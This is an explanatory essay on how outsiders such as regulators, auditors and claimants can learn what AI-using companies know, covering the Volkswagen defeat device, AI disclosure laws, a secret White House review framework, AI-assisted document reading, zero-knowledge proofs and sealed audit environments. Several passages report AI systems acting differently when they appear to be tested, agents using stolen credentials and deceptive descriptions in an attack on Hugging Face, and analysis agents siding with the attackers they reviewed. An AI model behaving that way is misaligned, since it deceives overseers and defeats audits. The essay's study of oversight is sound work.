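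From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit on nitrogen oxides in every official test. In those tests, a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds with the car on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software tracked the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls fully when the readings matched a test and cut them back on the road. The software did what the people behind it wanted. Regulators had plenty of information about these cars, but it misled them about emissions on the road.

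A team at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned the tests. The researchers put portable instruments in three diesel cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them over five routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed at or below the limit, which suggested that the instruments were not at fault. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers at a California state laboratory.

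The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen told regulators that the causes were technical and recalled the cars for a software update, but California tested them again and emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted what the software did in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Anyone can drive a car and measure its exhaust, so the researchers could show that Volkswagen's cars were dirty without seeing the company's records or code, or relying on its honesty. But they could not show why. Finding that out took another 16 months and a regulator that could keep new cars off the market.

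The volunteers who compared Instacart's prices ran a similar test, but outsiders can't run one on an unreleased model or an insurer's injury payments. An insurance regulator might be able to test the payments by mixing altered copies of old claims with real ones, so that the agents had no obvious way to tell them apart.

That precaution matters because an AI model can behave differently when tested even if no one designed it to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. When the person appeared to work at an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. However, while older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognized the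 person, Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt says this is no longer visible in newer ones.

### Do regulators have the staff?

A regulator that receives accurate records still needs people who can understand them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the American government was short of such people in 2026. PYMNTS quotes his complaint that the Trump administration had done "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work" before it began restricting new models. Khan served the other party, but people who didn't also want the government to have more capacity. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal center that tests AI models.

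CAISI has more to examine since it signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. For scale, OpenAI gave METR's three investigators about $400,000 in computing credits to study one incident for six days. A budget of $84 million would cover the computing for about 210 such studies, with nothing left for salaries.

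Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a standards body of independent experts under federal oversight. The AI companies that the experts judged would fund the body, much as brokerage firms fund their own regulator, Finra. One reason for the plan is to pay enough to attract experts, and the money would also buy computing power.

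In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes starting with government examiners and bringing in private auditors only if a good enough market for them develops. It argues that the government can keep deep expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously as the number of developers grows. Developers would pay the auditors through a fund that the regulator controls. No auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and auditors would rotate. The government alone would decide whether a developer's safety rules are good enough.

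Private auditors may be needed much sooner than that. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, has given leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. When Krywko wrote in September, no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves, which left only three months to agree on one.

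Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert in every role on the development team, because it can't audit work it doesn't understand. Chiodo also thinks documents alone are nearly useless to auditors, who mainly need to talk to staff. But the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls placing auditors inside companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An auditor who spends months among the staff may come to like them too much to criticize them.

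### What bank examiners may not repeat

American bank examiners get about as close to an owner's view as outsiders can. Agencies such as the Federal Reserve assign permanent teams to the largest banks. The examiners read internal risk reports, question executives and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its management, its ability to pay out cash and several other factors.

The public does not see examiners' ratings and criticisms of a bank, because federal rules treat them as confidential government information. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts examination reports from disclosure. A bank may not publish its own rating, even a good one.

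Regulators keep bank examinations secret mainly to prevent bank runs. If depositors read that examiners doubted a bank's ability to pay, each would have good reason to withdraw, and together they could destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered. Secrecy also encourages candor, because bankers would be more guarded with examiners if they expected their conversations to appear in the newspaper.

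When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The customers who withdrew $42 billion in a single day had not known about them. The Federal Reserve published the details the following month in a review by Michael Barr, its head of supervision. Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little about the problems they did find. Because the public had not seen the findings, nobody outside could tell the supervisors that they were acting too slowly.

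Publishing the findings a year earlier might have forced the bank to fix its problems, or might only have started the run sooner. The 2009 stress tests suggest that disclosure is less dangerous than regulators tend to assume. In the middle of a financial crisis, regulators published results for 19 large banks by name and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion, and no run followed. This doesn't prove that banks could safely publish everything, because it helped that the Treasury stood ready to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise it.

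The argument about bank runs doesn't carry over well to other industries. Customers who dislike what they read about an AI developer can cancel their subscriptions, but that won't bankrupt the company within days. Insurance regulators already publish more than bank regulators do. Many American states keep examiners' working papers confidential but release the final report on how an insurer treated its customers. An examiner who found the force threshold could include it in that report, where the claimant's lawyer could read it.

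### What AI developers publish and what they file

California, New York and the European Union have made rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. These rules cover catastrophes and other large-scale harms, so the claimant with the sore neck would learn nothing from them about a payment.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). They must also publish a report with each new model. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company, in what McGuireWoods (2025) describes as confidential summaries.

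New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It places extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses one. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, are still bound by the Act.

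| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company must publish | Its safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Only officials get | Serious incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; risk assessments of internal use | Incidents within 72 hours; risk assessments of internal use | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents; fuller safety reports under the code |
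| The company may leave out of public versions | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same as in California | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Internal use | The framework must cover it, but the assessments are confidential | Much the same as in California | Purely internal models mostly fall outside the Act; for models bound for the market, the code also covers risks during development |

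In all three places officials learn more than the public, and the difference is largest for models used internally. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that companies often use new models to advance their own research before releasing them. In California the public can read how a company plans to handle the risks of this internal use, but only the state sees what the company found.

Even the officials who receive incident reports learn fairly little from them. A report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use (Mayer Brown, 2025). Many alarming incidents may not qualify. A model's escape from its developer's control, for instance, counts only if someone dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to fit a different category. That category covers models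 that deceive their own developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and a company's lawyers could dispute nearly every term in it.

SB 53 does make companies easier to catch in a lie, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also makes their published promises binding. But an outsider who reads a company's framework can't see whether the company follows it, and the law doesn't guarantee that the framework is any good. Much depends on how California uses its powers, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI policy well beyond its borders.

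### A review process with secret rules

The federal government has gone further than any of these laws by keeping the rules themselves secret. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that companies would have up to 30 days to submit a model before its public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out a mandatory license.

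Officials finished the framework by August 1 and went over it three days later with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller firms. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies in the process would get the details, which left researchers, other policymakers and American allies to guess at its contents.

The word "voluntary" also understates the government's pressure on the companies. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they returned. PYMNTS reports that the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Outsiders can't judge whether these decisions were too strict or too lenient, because they don't know what standard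 the officials applied.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the nonprofit filed on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. Eight days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the president with 27 other groups, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but said the government had to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

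That worry has some basis. Officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration how much influence the industry had had (*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, Gold, 2026). None of this proves capture, but the framework's secrecy makes capture very hard to rule out and leaves an honest official no way to show that it hasn't happened.

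The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay confidential, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. This is surely right about the tests. If a company knew exactly which questions the government would use to check for help with biological weapons, it could train a model to pass them, and an attacker might learn something from the questions. But schools keep exam questions secret and still publish the syllabus and the pass mark. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* similarly proposes classified tests and a public threshold of computing power or capability, so developers would know whether the review covers them. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers as one of the questions nobody outside could answer.

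### Reporting how much of the research AI does

Companies increasingly use AI to build new AI systems, and outsiders have little idea how much of the work it does. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government more information about this practice.

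The group's August blueprint had a detailed plan for this. Developers would report every quarter, and within four business days of any major change, in filings modeled on those that listed companies make to securities regulators. Developers would give figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of AI-produced work that a person reviews. They would also have to say whether human supervisors can keep up with the volume of the AI's work and step in before it goes into use.

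Most of this information would stay with the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require public summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The government would also publish an annual report combining the companies' figures. A team modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks would examine each developer's safety practices, with access like that of bank examiners and a fair amount of the same secrecy.

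The public summaries improve on bank supervision, and a combined figure would be enough to follow the overall trend. But that figure would not show that one company had stopped reviewing its AI's work while four others had become more careful. Voters who wanted to know whether the government had noticed would have to rely on the government's own account.

### Is secrecy worth it?

Companies probably report more when they expect reports to stay private, but the regulator may not follow up on more incidents as a result. Suppose a developer has 20 worrying incidents in a year. If reports are confidential, it reports 18 and the regulator follows up on nine. If reports are public, the developer finds reasons to report only ten, but journalists and researchers press the regulator until it follows up on nine of those.

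With these invented numbers, confidentiality is better only if the regulator would follow up more than half of the reports without public pressure. When the reports are secret, outsiders can't tell whether it would. Barr's review suggests that even an experienced regulator, with examiners assigned to the bank, can follow up too few.

Penalties for failing to report would reduce the advantage of secrecy, and so would protecting employees who reveal what a company left out. Ezell and Bucknall list whistleblower protection and limits on confidentiality as policy options for stopping companies from hiding evidence of risk. Penalties deter less when a company can argue that an incident never met the definition, as it often could under SB 53.

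Publication also brings in people whom the regulator could never hire. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* cites a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users. OpenAI's own tests missed the problem, and the article argues that outside experts might have spotted it if they had known how the company tested. An agency short of staff would benefit greatly from free criticism by several hundred specialists, even if some of it is wrong.

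The strongest reason to keep a report secret is that it would help an attacker, for example by describing a security hole the company hasn't fixed. That reason no longer applies once the hole is fixed. A sensible rule would let officials withhold such details for a fixed period, say six months, and make them justify any extension. Commercial secrets also deserve some protection, but a company's wish to avoid embarrassment doesn't, so a regulator that approves redactions has to be able to tell the two apart.

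Aviation has a way to get frank reports and still publish them. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers. It removes details that identify people and puts reports in a public database. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty for it.

California will soon try something like this. Its Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing anonymized annual reports on safety incidents by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Anonymity works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. Only a handful of companies build the largest AI models, so a report detailed enough to be useful will often reveal which company it is about. If California puts anonymity first, it may have to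 remove most of what an outsider would want to know.

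## Could AI working for outsiders close the gap?

Regulators have too few experts, researchers have more documents than they can read, and the claimant with the sore neck doesn't know what a fair payment would be. AI can help with all three problems. Outsiders' understanding might grow as fast as the owner's, or faster, because they start out knowing so little. Anyone who expects the gap to widen has to explain why that won't happen.

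AI is already good at helping outsiders interpret the records they have, so it could narrow the gap where interpretation is the obstacle. It does much less to get them records they don't have, and it can verify a company's account only if someone gives it access to the evidence.

### What a better reader can find

On January 30, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice released about three million pages of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. At a minute a page, one person working full-time would need about 25 years to read them. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI agent that the *New York Times* used to search them. The agent turned a reporter's question into database searches of the Epstein releases, the newspaper's archive and headlines from other outlets, and it cited its sources so that the reporter could check the answer. A separate tool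 found duplicate documents, which made new material easier to spot. More than 100 journalists used the agent, and it contributed to at least 20 published stories.

Other newsrooms do similar work. The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI* reports that eight winners and finalists disclosed using AI in 2026, mainly to search large sets of documents. The Associated Press, for example, used AI to search tens of thousands of leaked documents on Chinese surveillance technology.

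AI can also help outsiders find what companies leave out of their disclosures. Companies registered with American securities regulators must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,229 filings by 328 companies with 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm. Two Claude models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, scoring 0.92 and 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

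For 1,901 of the incidents, the researchers had the company's filings from before and after. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose the incident's type of risk before it happened or in the next filing. Disclosures covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society at large. Alphabet, for instance, had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but nothing that matched a change to Google's search that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The share of incidents without a matching disclosure depends on how finely one divides the risks, but it was still 26% when the researchers counted disclosure of any AI harm as a match.

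Another AI-assisted reading shows that more text doesn't always mean more information. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) reports that passages about AI in securities filings grew about sixfold between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, while passages about AI in actual use grew only threefold, so their share fell from roughly one in four to one in seven. Human auditors checked a sample of the model's classifications, and correcting for its mistakes raised the estimated share by nearly five percentage points. That correction is large relative to the share itself, so outsiders still need people to check the model's classifications.

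Outsiders also need to check the prose an AI writes for them. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested language models on reporters' questions about sets of 10, 100 or 300 documents. The models added unsupported analysis of the documents' purpose and turned claims by particular people into general statements. A reporter who relied on such a model might read that nH Predict is only a guide, when the document says that UnitedHealth calls it one.

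The evidence that AI helps investors is weaker than it once seemed. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev reported that ChatGPT's much shorter summaries of companies' disclosures explained share-price reactions better than the originals did. They withdrew the paper in October 2025 because a co-author could not reproduce its key results.

Nearly half of the 2,175 retail investors surveyed in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) already used AI tools, mostly to gather and interpret information. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that AI use on the investment site Seeking Alpha was associated with less disagreement among users and a narrower gap between buying and selling prices, which often means that traders worry less about dealing with someone who knows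 more. But the association doesn't establish that AI use caused either result, and the study found large differences between Seeking Alpha and a Reddit forum.

### When companies know a machine is reading

In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2023), Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied how companies responded to automated readers of their filings long before ChatGPT. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads.

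Companies that expected more machine readers helped outsiders by making their filings easier to process, for instance by tagging tables so that software could recognize them. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability.

The companies also changed their wording. In 2011 researchers published a list of words that count as negative in finance, and many investors built it into their software. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer words from that list relative to near-synonyms found only in an older, general dictionary. Both sets of words would sound about equally gloomy to a human reader, so the companies were probably writing for the software. The effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of machine downloads went with about one fewer listed word per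 thousand. Cao and colleagues found a stronger effect among companies that needed outside finance or faced less risk of lawsuits.

A current language model is much harder to fool than a list of words, but companies can use the same models as their readers. The insurer could write twenty drafts of a letter using only true sentences, test them on the most popular chatbots, and send the one that most often leads the chatbots to tell a claimant that the payment looks normal.

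Companies may also publish less when outsiders get better at reading what they publish. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, compared companies followed by analysts with technical training, who were more likely to use AI, with companies without such analysts. The two groups had behaved alike before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Afterwards, the first group issued fewer forecasts relative to the second, a drop equal to 19.8% of the average rate.

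The researchers' explanation is that language models hallucinate, or make things up. When a company says nothing, a chatbot may supply a plausible forecast anyway, so the company loses less by staying silent. Readers also trust a real forecast less if they can't be sure it is real. Investors processed information faster at companies with technical analysts, but the researchers found no significant increase in the total amount of information in share prices. They warn that the period they studied was short and that other explanations are possible. Today's models also make things up less than the 2022 version of ChatGPT did, so this reason for silence may already be weaker.

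### What a better reader still can't see

AI could show that half of the incidents had no match in the companies' filings, but it couldn't supply the missing information. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. For the rest, Allmendinger and colleagues depended on public databases, which rely heavily on journalists and others noticing the harm. If nobody noticed an incident, AI couldn't use it to find an undisclosed risk. Likewise, AI could read the Epstein files only after the government released them.

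A reader who knows what is missing can at least ask for it. *FilingLoop* (2026) uses past reviews by securities regulators to test whether AI agents can spot important omissions in the filings of companies about to sell shares to the public, and request the missing facts. Such requests work well for a regulator because a company that wants to go public has to answer. A journalist's agent could ask the insurer an equally good question, but the insurer doesn't have to answer it and could repeat its statement about fair and prompt service.

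AI could also help claimants who pool their letters, even if the letters don't explain the insurer's decisions. Suppose an app collected the letters and photographs of 2,000 people with sore necks. Its own image model could estimate the force of each impact, and a sharp drop in payments below a certain force would reveal the insurer's threshold, perhaps even if the insurer changed it every month. This wouldn't require the insurer's cooperation, but the app still couldn't show how often the threshold is wrong or what the director knew about the errors.

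Outsiders can also get around missing records by testing the system directly. When Casper, Ezell and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), outside auditors of the leading private models could generally do little more than send inputs and examine outputs. The paper argues that such audits miss too much. A model has so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess where the problems are, and they can't tell whether a safe answer comes from the model or from a filter placed on top of it. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

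They wanted auditors to have more access, to the model's inner workings and to information about how the company built and used it. At the insurer, each kind of access would answer a different question:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could reveal about neck injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Inputs and outputs | Whether payments change when the photograph does |
| The whole model ("white-box") | Parameters, internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Which features of the photograph matter, and whether the model has hidden abilities |
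| Context ("outside-the-box") | Code, data, documents and the company's own tests | Why the insurer adopted the threshold, and that one in five low-paid claimants was really hurt |

An outsider with a very capable AI and unlimited queries could therefore find the threshold and still not learn the error rate, because that is in the insurer's records and not in the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access carries less risk of leaks, works on any kind of system and provides direct evidence of what the system does. The road tests of Volkswagen's diesels support that view. But Transluce found that models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking, which makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Maurice Chiodo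 told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model without the model detecting the audit. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt doubts that random samples of real use are enough, because they don't let auditors anticipate new problems.

### When outsiders borrow the company's AI

Outsiders also have to trust the AI that reads for them, which can be difficult. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model made by OpenAI, the company they were investigating. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model.

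The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR reports that they often sided with the agents whose transcripts they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies by Sol, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them and were not confident they would have caught it.

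A model from another developer would have reduced this danger, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read some of its most valuable secrets. Two techniques might make such checks easier for a company to accept. One proves a narrow fact about a model without revealing the model, and the other lets an outsider's AI read the records without releasing them.

### Proving which model made a decision

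Suppose the insurer shows the regulator a careful claims model but quietly uses a cheaper, harsher one on real claims. A zero-knowledge proof could expose the switch. This is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, applies it to language models, which process an input through a series of layers. For the insurer, it would work like this:

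1. The insurer publishes a fingerprint of its model, a short code computed from all the model's parameters. A change to any parameter would change the code, but nobody can work out the parameters from it.
2. The insurer runs a claim through the model and makes a fingerprint of the result after each layer.
3. For each layer, it creates a small proof that the layer turned one fingerprinted result into the next, using the parameters behind the published code.
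4. The regulator's software checks each proof, and checks that every layer started from the result that the previous layer produced. It then checks that the last fingerprint matches the payment the insurer reported.

The regulator learns nothing about the parameters or the intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a forged proof has a negligible chance of passing, about 3 in 10³⁷ for a model with 32 layers.

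The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. The largest complete layer that Wang measured was much narrower than those in any current language model and took 94 seconds to prove on an ordinary processor. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, Wang projects about 14 minutes on one graphics chip, or two minutes on twelve. The proofs would total only about 83 kilobytes. If the time grew in line with the number of parameters, a model a thousand times larger would need almost ten days on one chip. Using more chips would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation, and an agent may run its model hundreds of times to settle one claim.

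The part of the insurer's system that estimates force from a photograph could be much smaller. If it were about the size of GPT-2 Small and each proof took as long, the regulator could ask for proofs on 300 randomly chosen claims, which would take about 70 hours on one chip. If the insurer had used a different model on 1% of claims, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The insurer would have to record all its results before learning which claims the regulator had picked.

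Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. It doesn't show that the model is fair, that the photograph is genuine or that the insurer paid what the model recommended. Wang's method doesn't cover how the developer trained the model. Volkswagen could have passed such a check, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road.

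### Inspecting records in a sealed environment

Somebody has to read the claim files to find the error rate. Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors run any test on a model without being able to copy it, and they suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. A similar arrangement could protect the insurer's records.

First, the regulator and the insurer agree on a question and the form of the answer. They might ask what percentage of the people who were paid less because of a low estimated force later sent in evidence of a real neck injury. The insurer then loads its files onto a computer with no outside connection, and the regulator loads its own AI. Each side confirms that the other hasn't tampered with the software. The AI reads the files, and a simple program lets out only a number between 0 and 100. Finally, the computer erases everything else. The regulator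 learns that the answer is 20%, while the threshold, the medical records and the insurer's other rules stay secret.

Having an AI read the files might be cheap. If 100,000 files averaged 20,000 tokens each and the AI cost $3 per million tokens, reading them all once would cost $6,000. Human reviewers would need 25,000 hours. Agreeing on the question and checking the software would probably cost much more than the AI's reading.

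Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory and certify which program is running, so neither side has to take the other's word for it. But in 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from such processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which the insurer would have if the computer stood in its own building, so a neutral host would be safer.

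The insurer could also load an incomplete set of files. The regulator could check for this by getting the names of 30 claimants from doctors and looking for their files. If the insurer had left out a random 10% of files, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 was missing. Names from the regulator's own complaints desk would work less well, because the insurer might know who had complained and include their files.

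Follow-up questions are harder to allow because they can reveal the threshold. If it is one of 64 possible values, six well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. The insurer would want a strict limit on questions, but the director's conversations with the agents are useful in large part because he can ask follow-ups. A regulator that gets one percentage can't easily investigate why it is so high.

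The public would also have to trust an AI whose work it can't check. The regulator could add a hundred invented files with known answers and publish how many the AI got right. That would catch ordinary mistakes, but it might miss errors caused by files the insurer had written to mislead an AI.

### Questioning the owner's own AI

The insurer's agents already have access to the threshold, the date it took effect and its error rate. Letting outsiders question the agents would be much simpler than building a sealed environment, and it would solve the access problem. The agents could also explain the answers in plain English.

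But the agents would still be working for the insurer while they answered, and could choose the true facts that reflect best on it. A duty of candor would forbid this when a regulator asks, but the regulator would need a way to tell whether the agents were complying.

The regulator could instead take a copy of the agents, with their logs, and write its own instructions for them, which would make the regulator their principal for that session. The copy would be well informed, but it would still have whatever habits the insurer or its vendor had trained into it, such as describing low payments in favorable terms, so it would be safer to check its answers. The regulator could ask the copy why payments fell, then have its own AI rerun a thousand claims without the photographs to test the explanation.

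Claimants could not do any of this on their own. A claimant's AI would know more about insurance than the claimant, and it could ask the assistant on the insurer's website two hundred follow-up questions about the $900 without tiring. But the insurer could have its assistant decline to answer any of them.
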